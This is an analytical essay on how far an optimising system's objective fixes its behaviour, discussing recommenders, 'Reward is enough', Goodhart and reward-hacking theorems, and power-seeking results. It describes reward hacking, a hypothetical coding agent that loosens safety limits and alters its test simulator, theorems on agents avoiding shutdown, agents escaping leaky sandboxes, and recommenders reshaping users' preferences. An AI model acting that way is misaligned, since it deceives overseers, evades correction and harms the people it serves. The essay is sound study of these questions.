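# How far a stated objective determines what an optimising system does and how it affects society

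## What it would mean for an objective to fix behaviour

A video recommender is a program that chooses which videos to show each viewer. Suppose its designers set it to maximise watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. The program may learn to show gripping videos, and viewers may stay longer than they meant to. But whether this happens also depends on things the objective leaves open. These include the period over which the program counts minutes, whose viewing records it learned from, whether it can plan a month ahead or only guess the next click, and how viewers and video makers respond.

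The counting period alone can reverse the program's choice. Suppose a shouting match holds a viewer for 30 minutes tonight but annoys them into staying away for the next two days. A quiz show holds the same viewer for 20 minutes tonight and 20 minutes on each of the next two evenings. A program that maximises tonight's watch time picks the shouting match, 30 minutes against 20, while one that maximises watch time over all three days picks the quiz show, 60 minutes against 30.

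Recommenders, game-playing programs and chatbots that learn from human ratings are all optimising systems, which engineers build to score well on some measure. Critics and defenders often cite that measure to explain what such systems do and how they affect people. Experiments can help show how much the measure explains, but the word "objective" refers to several things, and the experiments make sense only once these are distinguished.

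### From a stated objective to an effect on society

The stated objective is the quantity the designers say the system should maximise or minimise. The implemented objective is the reward, loss or score that the code computes, and the two may differ. For example, if the stated objective is "watch time", the code might count the minutes a video plays per session, even when nobody is watching. An optimiser is any process that searches for options that score well on an objective, including a training algorithm, a trained agent or a company tuning its product. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation.

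Designers usually use watch time as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something else they want, perhaps satisfied viewers. Specification gaming (also called reward hacking) means scoring well on the implemented objective in a way the designers did not intend, as when the recommender raises its score by favouring ten-hour videos that people leave running overnight. A side effect is a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises, such as a viewer's lost sleep when the score contains no term for sleep.

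Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, shows how an objective gets into a policy. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, set out the standard arrangement. An agent receives an observation, chooses an action in the light of everything it has observed and done so far, and then receives a new observation together with a single number, the reward. The thing to maximise is a cumulative total, for instance

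G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ near 0 the recommender cares about tonight's minutes; with γ near 1 it weighs next month's almost as heavily.

In training, the policy starts with some probability of taking each action, the program acts, and the algorithm compares the resulting total with the total it expected. Suppose the recommender offers thrillers and cookery videos equally often, and thrillers bring 10 minutes on average and cookery 4. The expected total is 7 minutes. Thrillers bring 3 more than that and cookery 3 less, so the algorithm makes thrillers more likely and cookery less likely, then repeats the process. In games, the result arrives only at the end, so the algorithm carries it backward through the game and corrects its estimate of how good each move was, as LeCun and Manyika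 (2026) describe in *Learning Abstractions*. Chatbot training is simpler. People rate the outputs, and the algorithm adjusts the model to favour the ones they liked.

A reward in this loop changes the policy only through actions that the program has tried. If the recommender never offers documentaries, the 15 minutes they would have brought can't change the policy, though rewards from similar videos may still affect how it ranks documentaries. The alignment researcher Alex Turner goes further and argues that reward is a tool for shaping a policy, and that the resulting policy need not pursue reward as its goal.

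So there is a chain with three links. Programmers turn the stated objective into an implemented one, training turns the implemented objective into behaviour, and behaviour, out in the world, has effects on society. Any link can give way while the others hold. In rough notation,

B = f(O, A, D, M, E)

Here B is behaviour, O the implemented objective, A the learning algorithm (including how long it runs), D the training data, M the starting model that training modifies, and E the environment in which the system acts. The effect on society is in turn a function of B and of social circumstances, such as how many people use the system, what else they do with their day, and what rival companies offer.

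We use separate letters for the objective, O, and the environment, E, so that we can ask what happens when only one of them changes. Silver and colleagues place the reward signal inside the environment, which suits their purposes but rules out that question. Viewers are part of both the environment the recommender learns from and the society it affects, so the recommender learns from people it has influenced. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has this loop in mind when he argues that a recommender can get more clicks by making its users more predictable.

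### Three claims about objectives

Somebody who says that a system's objective determines what it does may mean one of three things, and they need different evidence.

The strong claim, sufficiency, is that the objective alone determines the system's behaviour and, through that behaviour, its effect on society. The most extreme version, which ignores even the environment, is false because a chess program and a Go program can both have winning as their objective but cannot make the same moves. The version worth testing holds that, for a given objective and environment, the choice of algorithm, data and starting model makes no lasting difference.

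The convergence claim is that as optimisation grows stronger, through more training or more search, behaviour moves closer to whatever the implemented objective rewards most, whether or not anyone intended that behaviour. On this view, a weakly trained recommender's behaviour may come mostly from its data, but with enough training it comes mostly from the score the system is trained to maximise.

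Under the several-causes claim, O is one of five inputs to f, and its weight varies from case to case. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio takes a similar view of danger. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he said at a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026 that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it to act. On this account, the goal does not produce the harm unless the other two conditions are also present.

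The several-causes claim contradicts the sufficiency claim but is compatible with the convergence claim, because behaviour can trend towards the objective while other factors influence it along the way.

### The case for the strong claim

Silver and colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind, make the boldest published argument for the power of a single objective. They hypothesise that every ability we count as intelligent serves one end, collecting as much reward as possible from the agent's environment. The older approach gave each ability its own target, such as labelling objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues propose that one reward, in a rich enough environment, will produce all of these abilities. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recover the ones it buried and social skill to protect them from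 thieves. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness must tell dirty plates from clean ones, and would do better if it could persuade children to make less mess.

The best evidence in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games. Its reward was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier Go programs had separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames, and their makers struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all these skills together, including new openings and a balance of attack and defence that nobody had managed to formalise. The same method applied to chess produced different skills, such as keeping the king safe and the pieces mobile.

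This supports the sufficiency claim less than the title suggests, because the hypothesis concerns which *abilities* appear, and Silver and colleagues attribute those mostly to the environment. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation. They conclude that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. If so, a pebble collector and a kitchen robot would share many abilities despite having different objectives, and the objective would mainly determine what those abilities are used for. AlphaZero also supports this, since it learned different skills in two games under the same reward scheme.

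Silver and colleagues also assume that optimisation succeeds. They argue that any behaviour that maximises reward in a complex world must show the abilities needed there, and they define a good agent as one that maximises reward well, perhaps using algorithms not yet discovered. This argument concerns the end point of optimisation, and it fits the convergence claim better than the sufficiency claim. For actual learning systems, they concede that how fast and how far abilities emerge depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and inductive biases, which are a learner's built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others.

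Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now heads the company AMI Labs, comes at the matter as an engineer. LeCun's proposal is to build machines in which the objective does govern behaviour. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that plan their actions to fulfil an objective and are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The central part is a world model, a learned predictor that takes the present state of the world and a possible action and returns the next state. As LeCun explains in the conversation with Manyika, a system with such a model can start from a desired end state and search for the sequence of actions that leads there. Guardrails then enter as conditions on the search. In outline, the planner looks for actions a₁, …, aₙ that minimise

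cost(predicted outcome), subject to every guardrail holding in the predicted outcome.

In an objective-driven system, the objective acts at the moment of choice, whereas a chatbot's objective affects its behaviour only through past training. LeCun points out that such training can cover the common questions but not the endless variety of unusual ones. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he made the case again in Seoul on 12 October 2026, saying that large language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions. *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (金融界, 2026) adds that LeCun thinks fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain such models fully, and that he expects objective-driven systems to check safety constraints before they act. He granted that this is not a simple technical task, but said engineering can solve it.

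If the engineering works, the algorithm and the starting model would matter less, but the world model, which comes from data, would matter a great deal. Errors in it can lead to the wrong behaviour even when the objective and guardrail are both in place. For example, a robot may have a guardrail that its arm must never pass within half a metre of a person. If its world model wrongly predicts where the person will be standing, a movement can pass the check and the arm can still hit them.

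LeCun himself also puts much of the blame for recent accidents on the environment. In July 2026 agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said of such incidents that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off computers meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. The quoted remark sounds as if the objective was sufficient to produce the behaviour. But his criticism of the sandboxes implies that the same agents with the same instructions would have done no such harm in better ones, which makes the objective one cause among several.

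### Replies to "Reward is enough"

The published replies attack the hypothesis from different sides, and not all of them damage the claim that objectives fix behaviour.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that Silver and colleagues offer repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. The objection has some merit, because Silver and colleagues themselves note that for any behaviour one can, in principle, write a reward that the behaviour maximises. An observer who sees a squirrel burying nuts can therefore always name a reward that fits, and finding one doesn't support the thesis. Silver and colleagues reply that they are making a stronger claim, that abilities arise from rewards nobody designed to produce them. That claim can be tested, but only by an experiment in which someone fixes the reward beforehand,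 not by explaining behaviour afterwards.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that the kitchen robot need not learn tact and careful handling to maximise cleanliness. It might instead destroy every source of mess, "utensils, pets, children, along with their parents", and have a clean kitchen for good. To prevent this, somebody has to add constraints, and Glukhov argues that these come from outside the task, from a person who already knows what the robot must not do. A defender can include the constraints in the reward, but Glukhov answers that someone must redo this work for each new arrival in the household, such as a toddler or a parakeet, and that a more capable robot needs more constraints.

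This is a strong objection to using simple rewards. Whether it also counts against the idea that rewards fix behaviour depends on how scrubbing and destroying the household score. If destroying the household scores highest, a robot that does it has followed its objective exactly, as the convergence claim predicts. If the two score equally well, the reward does not determine which one the robot does, and something else must. Whether a real robot would ever find the destructive solution also depends on what it tries in training and what its arms can lift.

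The most technical reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), accepts that maximising reward can produce some abilities, such as imitation, but disputes that the reward can be a single number (a scalar). Most real tasks involve conflicting goals. The usual remedy is to multiply each goal's score by a weight and add the results, but the paper points out that this method can never select some good compromises. Suppose a self-driving car chooses among three driving styles, scored from 0 to 10 on comfort and on speed: gentle (10, 0), fast (0, 10) and moderate (4, 4). With weight w on comfort and 1 − w on speed, gentle scores 10w, fast scores 10(1 − w) and moderate always scores 4. At least one of the extremes scores 5 or more, so no choice of w selects the moderate style, even for a passenger who would hate a zero on either count.

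A designer can avoid this problem with a different formula, for instance by scoring each trip on the worse of its two marks. The score is then no longer a sum of rewards collected along the way, which is the form that standard reinforcement learning uses. A preference such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties" is harder to capture. It is a lexicographic ordering, and Vamplew and colleagues note that such orderings cannot be represented as a single number. They recommend a vector of rewards, with one entry per goal, and warn that a powerful system built on a single number carries an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

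On this reply, the objective still determines behaviour, since a vector of rewards plus a rule for trading them off is itself an objective. But one of its examples bears on the sufficiency claim. A car learns to drive under a reward that balances travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. When fuel prices jump, the designers rewrite the reward, but the car's policy doesn't change until it is retrained. Until then, the old training explains the car's behaviour better than the new objective does.

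### Two comparisons

Two controlled comparisons would distinguish between the three claims. In an objective swap, the experimenter changes O and keeps the algorithm, data, starting model and environment the same. For example, the same recommender could be set, with the same viewers, first to maximise minutes watched and then to maximise viewers' ratings. In a fixed-objective comparison, the experimenter keeps O the same and changes something else, such as the starting model or the length of training.

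Swapping one objective for another is informative only if the two rank policies differently. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, so finding no change in behaviour after that swap means nothing. Optimising for minutes watched may also lead to much the same videos as optimising for ratings, in which case swapping them reveals little. When two systems share an objective but one has barely begun to learn, a difference in their behaviour shows only that training takes time. A pair of systems that score equally well on the same objective but behave differently is better evidence that the objective does not fix behaviour.

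| Claim | Objective swap | Fixed-objective comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | For: behaviour follows the new objective, whatever the rest of the set-up. Against: behaviour stays put although the objectives disagree. | For: systems behave alike across algorithms, data and starting models. Against: equally high-scoring systems behave differently. |
| Convergence | For: with more training, each system moves closer to what its own objective rewards most. Against: more training brings no such movement. | For: differences shrink as optimisation grows stronger. Against: differences persist or widen. |
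| Several causes | For: behaviour changes, by an amount that depends on the rest of the set-up. Against: behaviour never changes, or follows the objective completely. | For: behaviour changes. Against: behaviour never changes. |

People most often show the power of objectives by citing cases where changing a system's objective changes its behaviour. These cases are weak evidence that the objective alone is sufficient to fix behaviour, because the several-causes claim predicts them too. Comparisons between systems with the same objective can count more heavily against sufficiency. One clean case in which such systems are equally successful but behave differently is enough to refute it as a general rule, though sufficiency may still hold in narrow settings such as a solved board game with one winning move.

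Both comparisons can also be used to study effects on society if the experimenter measures people as well as the system. A platform might change its ranking objective and find that the feed changes a great deal while its users' opinions or moods hardly change. The objective would then strongly affect the system's behaviour but have little effect on society. Effects on society can also change while the objective stays the same. A ranking rule kept for years may affect a thousand early users one way and a billion users quite differently, once publishers have learned to write for it.

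## Mathematical results on what an objective settles and leaves open

Mathematicians can change only an agent's objective, or keep the objective the same and change something else, because they choose a theorem's assumptions. But the agents they study are far simpler than real systems and usually far better at optimising. Some theorems support the idea that an objective determines behaviour, and the most direct support comes from theorems about objectives that leave something out.

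### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. The person cares about several attributes of the world and would always like more of each. The robot's objective is a proxy that counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot changes the world little by little until its proxy score is as high as possible.

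If the world then settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy score and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

Take a viewer with 10 free hours a week, who spends *a* hours on videos and *b* hours with friends. Suppose the true value of her week is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. A recommender's proxy counts only *a*.

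| Hours of video (a) | Hours with friends (b) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

More viewing makes her week better up to 5 hours and worse after that. Once the recommender fills all 10 hours, she is worse off than when it started.

Her loss stops there because she can't spend fewer than zero hours with friends. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a harsher result for worlds in which a missing attribute can fall very far. They also assume that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when returns diminish. Under these conditions, fully optimising any incomplete proxy drives true value below any given level. This holds for every algorithm that maximises the proxy score, so it strongly supports the convergence claim.

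The paper applies the model to a feed whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of interactions, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, true value is highest at 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and quality of interactions gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true value rises for a while and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

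Changing the objective at the right moment prevents the damage. When the viewer watches 2 hours a week, one more hour of video adds about twice as much to her week as one more hour with friends, so optimising a proxy that counts only video benefits her. At 5 hours of each, one more hour of either adds the same amount. A supervisor who switches the recommender off at that point, or gives it a new proxy, keeps the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this kind of repeated correction can work in general, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

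Suppose the platform caps viewing at 5 hours a week. The highest possible proxy score is then 5, and the recommender gets it whether the viewer spends 5 hours with her friends or none. The objective therefore leaves the value of her week anywhere from 2.24 to 4.47. One recommender might fill the 5 hours and leave the rest of her week alone, while another might also break up her evenings with notifications that lead to no extra viewing. Both get a perfect score on the same objective in the same environment, so sufficiency fails as a general rule.

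The theorem doesn't cover the capped case, because it assumes that lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. Once viewing has reached the cap, taking more of her time can't increase it. The objective therefore determined the value of the attribute it left out only because the environment forced a trade-off.

### Proxies that are safe to optimise

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true objective but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this hope a precise form. Write J₁(π) for the expected total that a policy π earns on the proxy, and J₂(π) for what it earns on the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

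J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true score. If no pair of policies allows this, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are hackable because they rank some cleaning plans in opposite orders. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 and 2. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards don't rank any pair of the robot's eight possible plans in opposite orders, so they are not hackable.

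The proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and so averages 0.6 points a day on both rewards. Another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day, averaging 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second earns more true reward.

The paper's main theorem generalises this. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same score, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. If the available policies include even a small region where they can vary in every direction, an unhackable proxy must be trivial or equivalent to the true reward, so no useful simplification is always safe.

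The result is broad because a policy's expected total reward is a sum over situations and actions. Each term is the reward for taking an action in a situation, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which it increases fastest in the space of those frequencies. When these directions differ for two reward functions, some small change in the frequencies raises the total for one and lowers it for the other. Any region of the space with room to move in every direction allows such a change. The argument needs no assumption about how the environment works. It also holds if one considers only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only those that almost never act at random.

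The definition is also very strict, which makes the theorem less alarming than it sounds. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to find either one. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because some conceivable policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They proved that a good proxy score is not enough by itself to establish that the result is good. Whether a given system goes wrong depends on the policies its training passes through.

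They also show that if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, safe and non-trivial proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in that proof, then poses a parallel problem that compares two models of the world under one reward instead of two rewards in one world. For example, a delivery robot's map might show a bridge as open when it is closed. The reward for quick delivery is the same in either case, but the bridge route ranks first according to the map and last in reality.

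On large sets of policies, such reversals are as hard to avoid as reward hacking, and here even a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety. This matters for planners like the one LeCun proposes, since two of them could share an objective and still prefer different plans because their world models differ. The paper offers a partial remedy, which is to limit how many steps ahead the planner looks so that the harm from any reversal stays below a chosen level. A planner that optimises only its immediate reward does not have this problem.

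### How much damage a proxy does

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Recent theorems show that this is sometimes false, and that whether it holds depends on how the measure's errors are distributed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write

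measure = goal + error

and look at what happens to the goal among the options with the very highest measure. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that a top score still usually reflects a good option. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are uncommon but not vanishingly so, the top scores come mostly from extreme errors. Ten-hour videos left running overnight would give a recommender errors of this sort.

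They offer a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. A measure that looks excellent on ordinary cases can therefore be bad at identifying the best ones. They find the same danger in a small simulation of a recommender that changes its user's tastes.

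Their main theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and work out two cases in detail. In the mild case, goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. Among the very top scorers, the measure becomes useless for telling options apart, but the average goal value still rises with the threshold, a result the paper calls benign. For example, if the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are independent, options that score above a very high threshold *m* have an average goal value of about 0.8*m*.

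In the severe case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, as it would be if the worst videos were also the most likely to run unwatched. Raising the bar then drives the goal towards its minimum. With one choice of tail, each doubling of the bar cuts the average goal to a quarter. A lighter tail makes the fall faster in this model, because only options with a very small goal can then produce the extreme errors. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing how error and goal are related as well as how heavy the tail is.

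The standard safeguard against reward errors in chatbot training is the KL penalty, which reduces a model's reward as its output probabilities move away from a reference model's. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that its effectiveness depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets usefulness grow without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can get an enormous reward while being no more useful than the reference model. It almost always answers as the reference model would, but very rarely gives an answer that the reward model far overrates. These rare answers greatly raise its average reward, while the penalty stays small because its output probabilities have hardly changed.

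Kwa and colleagues then sampled the scores of two openly available reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They therefore didn't observe the catastrophic case, which remains possible. But they doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness, and they expect that future reward sources could have heavier tails.

A different optimiser can avoid this failure with the same faulty reward. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. This is another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and it rises much more when a once-rare answer becomes common. They prove that the new penalty limits the inflation of the reward in cases where the KL penalty may not. A penalty is arguably part of the implemented objective, so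 this result may come from changing the objective rather than the optimiser. However, they also prove a limit for best-of-n, which draws *n* answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n adds no penalty to the score, so the difference there comes from the search method.

The amount of data matters too. Chatbot designers usually learn their proxy from people's choices between pairs of answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on how much true reward anyone can gain from such data. It grows roughly as

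√min(log n, K)

where *n* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far the chatbot may move from its starting model. If the comparisons are the bottleneck, going from a thousand to a million of them raises the ceiling by only about 41%. In experiments with a large reward model standing in for human judges, the formula fitted the results closely. Two companies with the same stated objective, to give people the answers they prefer, may therefore end up with chatbots of different quality because one collected more comparisons.

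In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the most pessimistic argument of this kind. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent achieves them. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and loses points for power cuts. Most cuts happen because safety sensors trip, so a very capable agent could loosen the safety limits to raise its score, and then alter the simulator that tests its code. An incompetent agent with the same objective would do little harm because it would struggle to get code changes accepted.

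Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an objective must contain a great deal of information about people's preferences for a fully capable agent to pursue it safely. In their simplest model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome is within the agent's reach in only one world in a million, and the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. The lower bound on the information needed is then only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. They expect realistic figures to be vastly larger, because fully describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

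The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about others. People do generalise between outcomes, and so do reward models. The paper extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argues that specifying the objective remains a heavy burden, but it still treats the groups as independent of one another. It also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Even when an objective contains very little information, some proxy improves things if the agent optimises it only mildly. The same objective can then help or harm depending on how hard the agent pursues it. This fits the convergence claim, and it counts against sufficiency for any system that does not optimise fully.

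### What behaviour reveals about an objective

Critics of technology companies often have to infer a feed's objective from what the feed does. This is much harder than working out a system's behaviour from a stated objective.

Different objectives can have the same best policy, as when a designer doubles every reward or adds the same constant to each. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious case, known as reward shaping. Give each situation *s* a number Φ(s), and at every step add

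γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

to the reward. Over a long run the additions cancel, each step's gain against the next step's charge, until only −Φ(starting situation) is left. No policy can affect that amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A maze robot could receive a bonus for each step towards the exit and an almost equal charge for each step back, and its best route would not change. It might learn the route much sooner, however, so halfway through training two robots with equivalent objectives may behave quite differently.

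One objective can also have many best policies, as the capped recommender showed. If a chatbot's reward model gives the same top score to fifty different poems, the chatbot scores equally well whether it varies them or always writes the same one. Marklund and colleagues had to add a tie-breaking rule to their model before the objective determined a single policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into conduct and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so the policy alone does not determine the reward. The proof is simple, because a planner that ignores its reward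 and always outputs π is enough.

Three different accounts of a man who watches videos until three in the morning predict exactly the same viewing. He may want videos and plan well. He may want sleep but give in to whatever is on the screen. Or he may detest videos and always choose whatever he detests most.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour doesn't identify the reward behind it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Some absurd accounts are even shorter than the sensible one, such as one in which the person has no preferences and the planner simply lists what they do. Watching the person in more situations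 may not settle the matter either. An observer has to make an assumption about how people plan that can't be inferred from the behaviour.

For a recommender, this makes it harder for designers to learn what viewers want from viewers' clicks. It also makes it harder for outsiders to infer a company's objective from its feed. The company's engineers are in a better position because they can read the implemented objective in the code.

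A still more basic problem is that any behaviour fits some objective, as with the squirrel that buries nuts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) restates a theorem that economists often rely on. If someone's preferences among gambles are complete, consistent and well-behaved in two further ways, that person acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. Such a person cannot, for example, prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. But if utility can depend on the whole history of what an agent did, no behaviour is ruled out. A utility function that assigns 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other history makes whatever the agent did optimal.

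*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that any behaviour can trivially be described as maximising expected utility over histories, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this includes an "agent" that does nothing. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes the same point using a constant utility function. Treating something as if it maximised a constant leads to no false predictions, but only because it leads to no substantive predictions.

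The triviality objection is that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. It defeats the view that objectives determine behaviour when the objective is inferred from the behaviour itself. Someone who sees a feed full of quarrels and concludes that it maximises quarrels has only redescribed the feed. The view remains informative if the objective comes from the code or the designers' records. It is also somewhat informative if only certain utility functions are allowed, such as those that depend only on minutes watched.

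### Similar behaviour under many objectives

An observer can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing its objective. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems of this kind about agents that always act optimally for their reward.

A robot at a fork can go left to one resting place or right to two, and it will stay for good wherever it ends up. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three places in six orders, and in four of them the 3 lies on the right. A robot that maximises long-run reward should therefore go right under most of these reward functions, whatever the places are. The theorems extend this counting to much larger worlds. If the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, plus some more, then most ways of assigning rewards favour the larger side.

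Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, on average across many reward functions. If each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one place can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two places can expect 2/3. An agent that goes right at the fork gains power in this sense.

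Being switched off resembles the left path because it leads to a single state in which nothing further happens. If an agent can end up in one "off" state or any of 99 others, a state other than "off" is best under 99 of every 100 arrangements of the rewards. This reasoning leads to the result that has drawn the most attention, that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

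In the terms of the two comparisons, this is an objective swap in which one broad feature of behaviour usually stays the same, so the environment explains that feature better than any particular objective does. Objectives still matter, though. A robot rewarded only for being in the "off" state will go straight there, and designers choose rewards for a purpose rather than at random. The theorem is also consistent with the form of sufficiency worth testing, which takes the environment as given.

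The main objection is that the theorem describes optimal policies, which no real training process is known to produce. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up, partly addresses this gap. It shows that similar results hold for agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect them towards different outcomes. This includes agents that plan poorly but still respond to their goals.

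But a trained system may not respond to its reward in this way once training is over. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes its prediction only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", and whether they do is disputed. Turner himself has argued that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal, which is a reason to doubt that they do. A chatbot that has learned to give polite answers may keep giving them without tending to protect its source of reward.

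Philosophers have also questioned how much the theorems predict. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that this tells us little about what an agent will do in the many situations where no option clearly offers more power than the others. According to the paper, predictions should be better where an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither these theorems nor the informal arguments establish a tendency strong enough to show that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk.

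Both sides would need a way to infer from the details of an agent's training what the agent pursues. Nobody has a theory that can do this yet, and *Math for AI safety* says one "would be an important advance".

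## Models of systems that change the people they predict

A recommender scored on clicks can raise its score by learning more about what its users like, or by changing what they like so that their clicks are easier to predict. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that social media algorithms do the latter, with grave results for society.

### Russell's argument and its critics

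Russell writes that such algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the feed shows. An algorithm that can predict a user's clicks can fill the feed with items the user will click on. People with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so an algorithm that maximises clicks will learn to shift people's preferences, often towards the extremes. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism and perhaps the end of NATO among the consequences. Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us* reproduces a passage in which he adds that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but influence billions of people.

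Suppose, using invented numbers, that a moderate user clicks on 30% of the items she is shown. Showing her fifty partisan items would turn her into a partisan, but she would click on only 20% of them. After that, she would click on 50% of items. Converting her would therefore produce more clicks in total only if she were shown more than 75 items. An algorithm that counts only the next click would never start converting her, because she would be less likely to click on the first partisan item than on her usual items.

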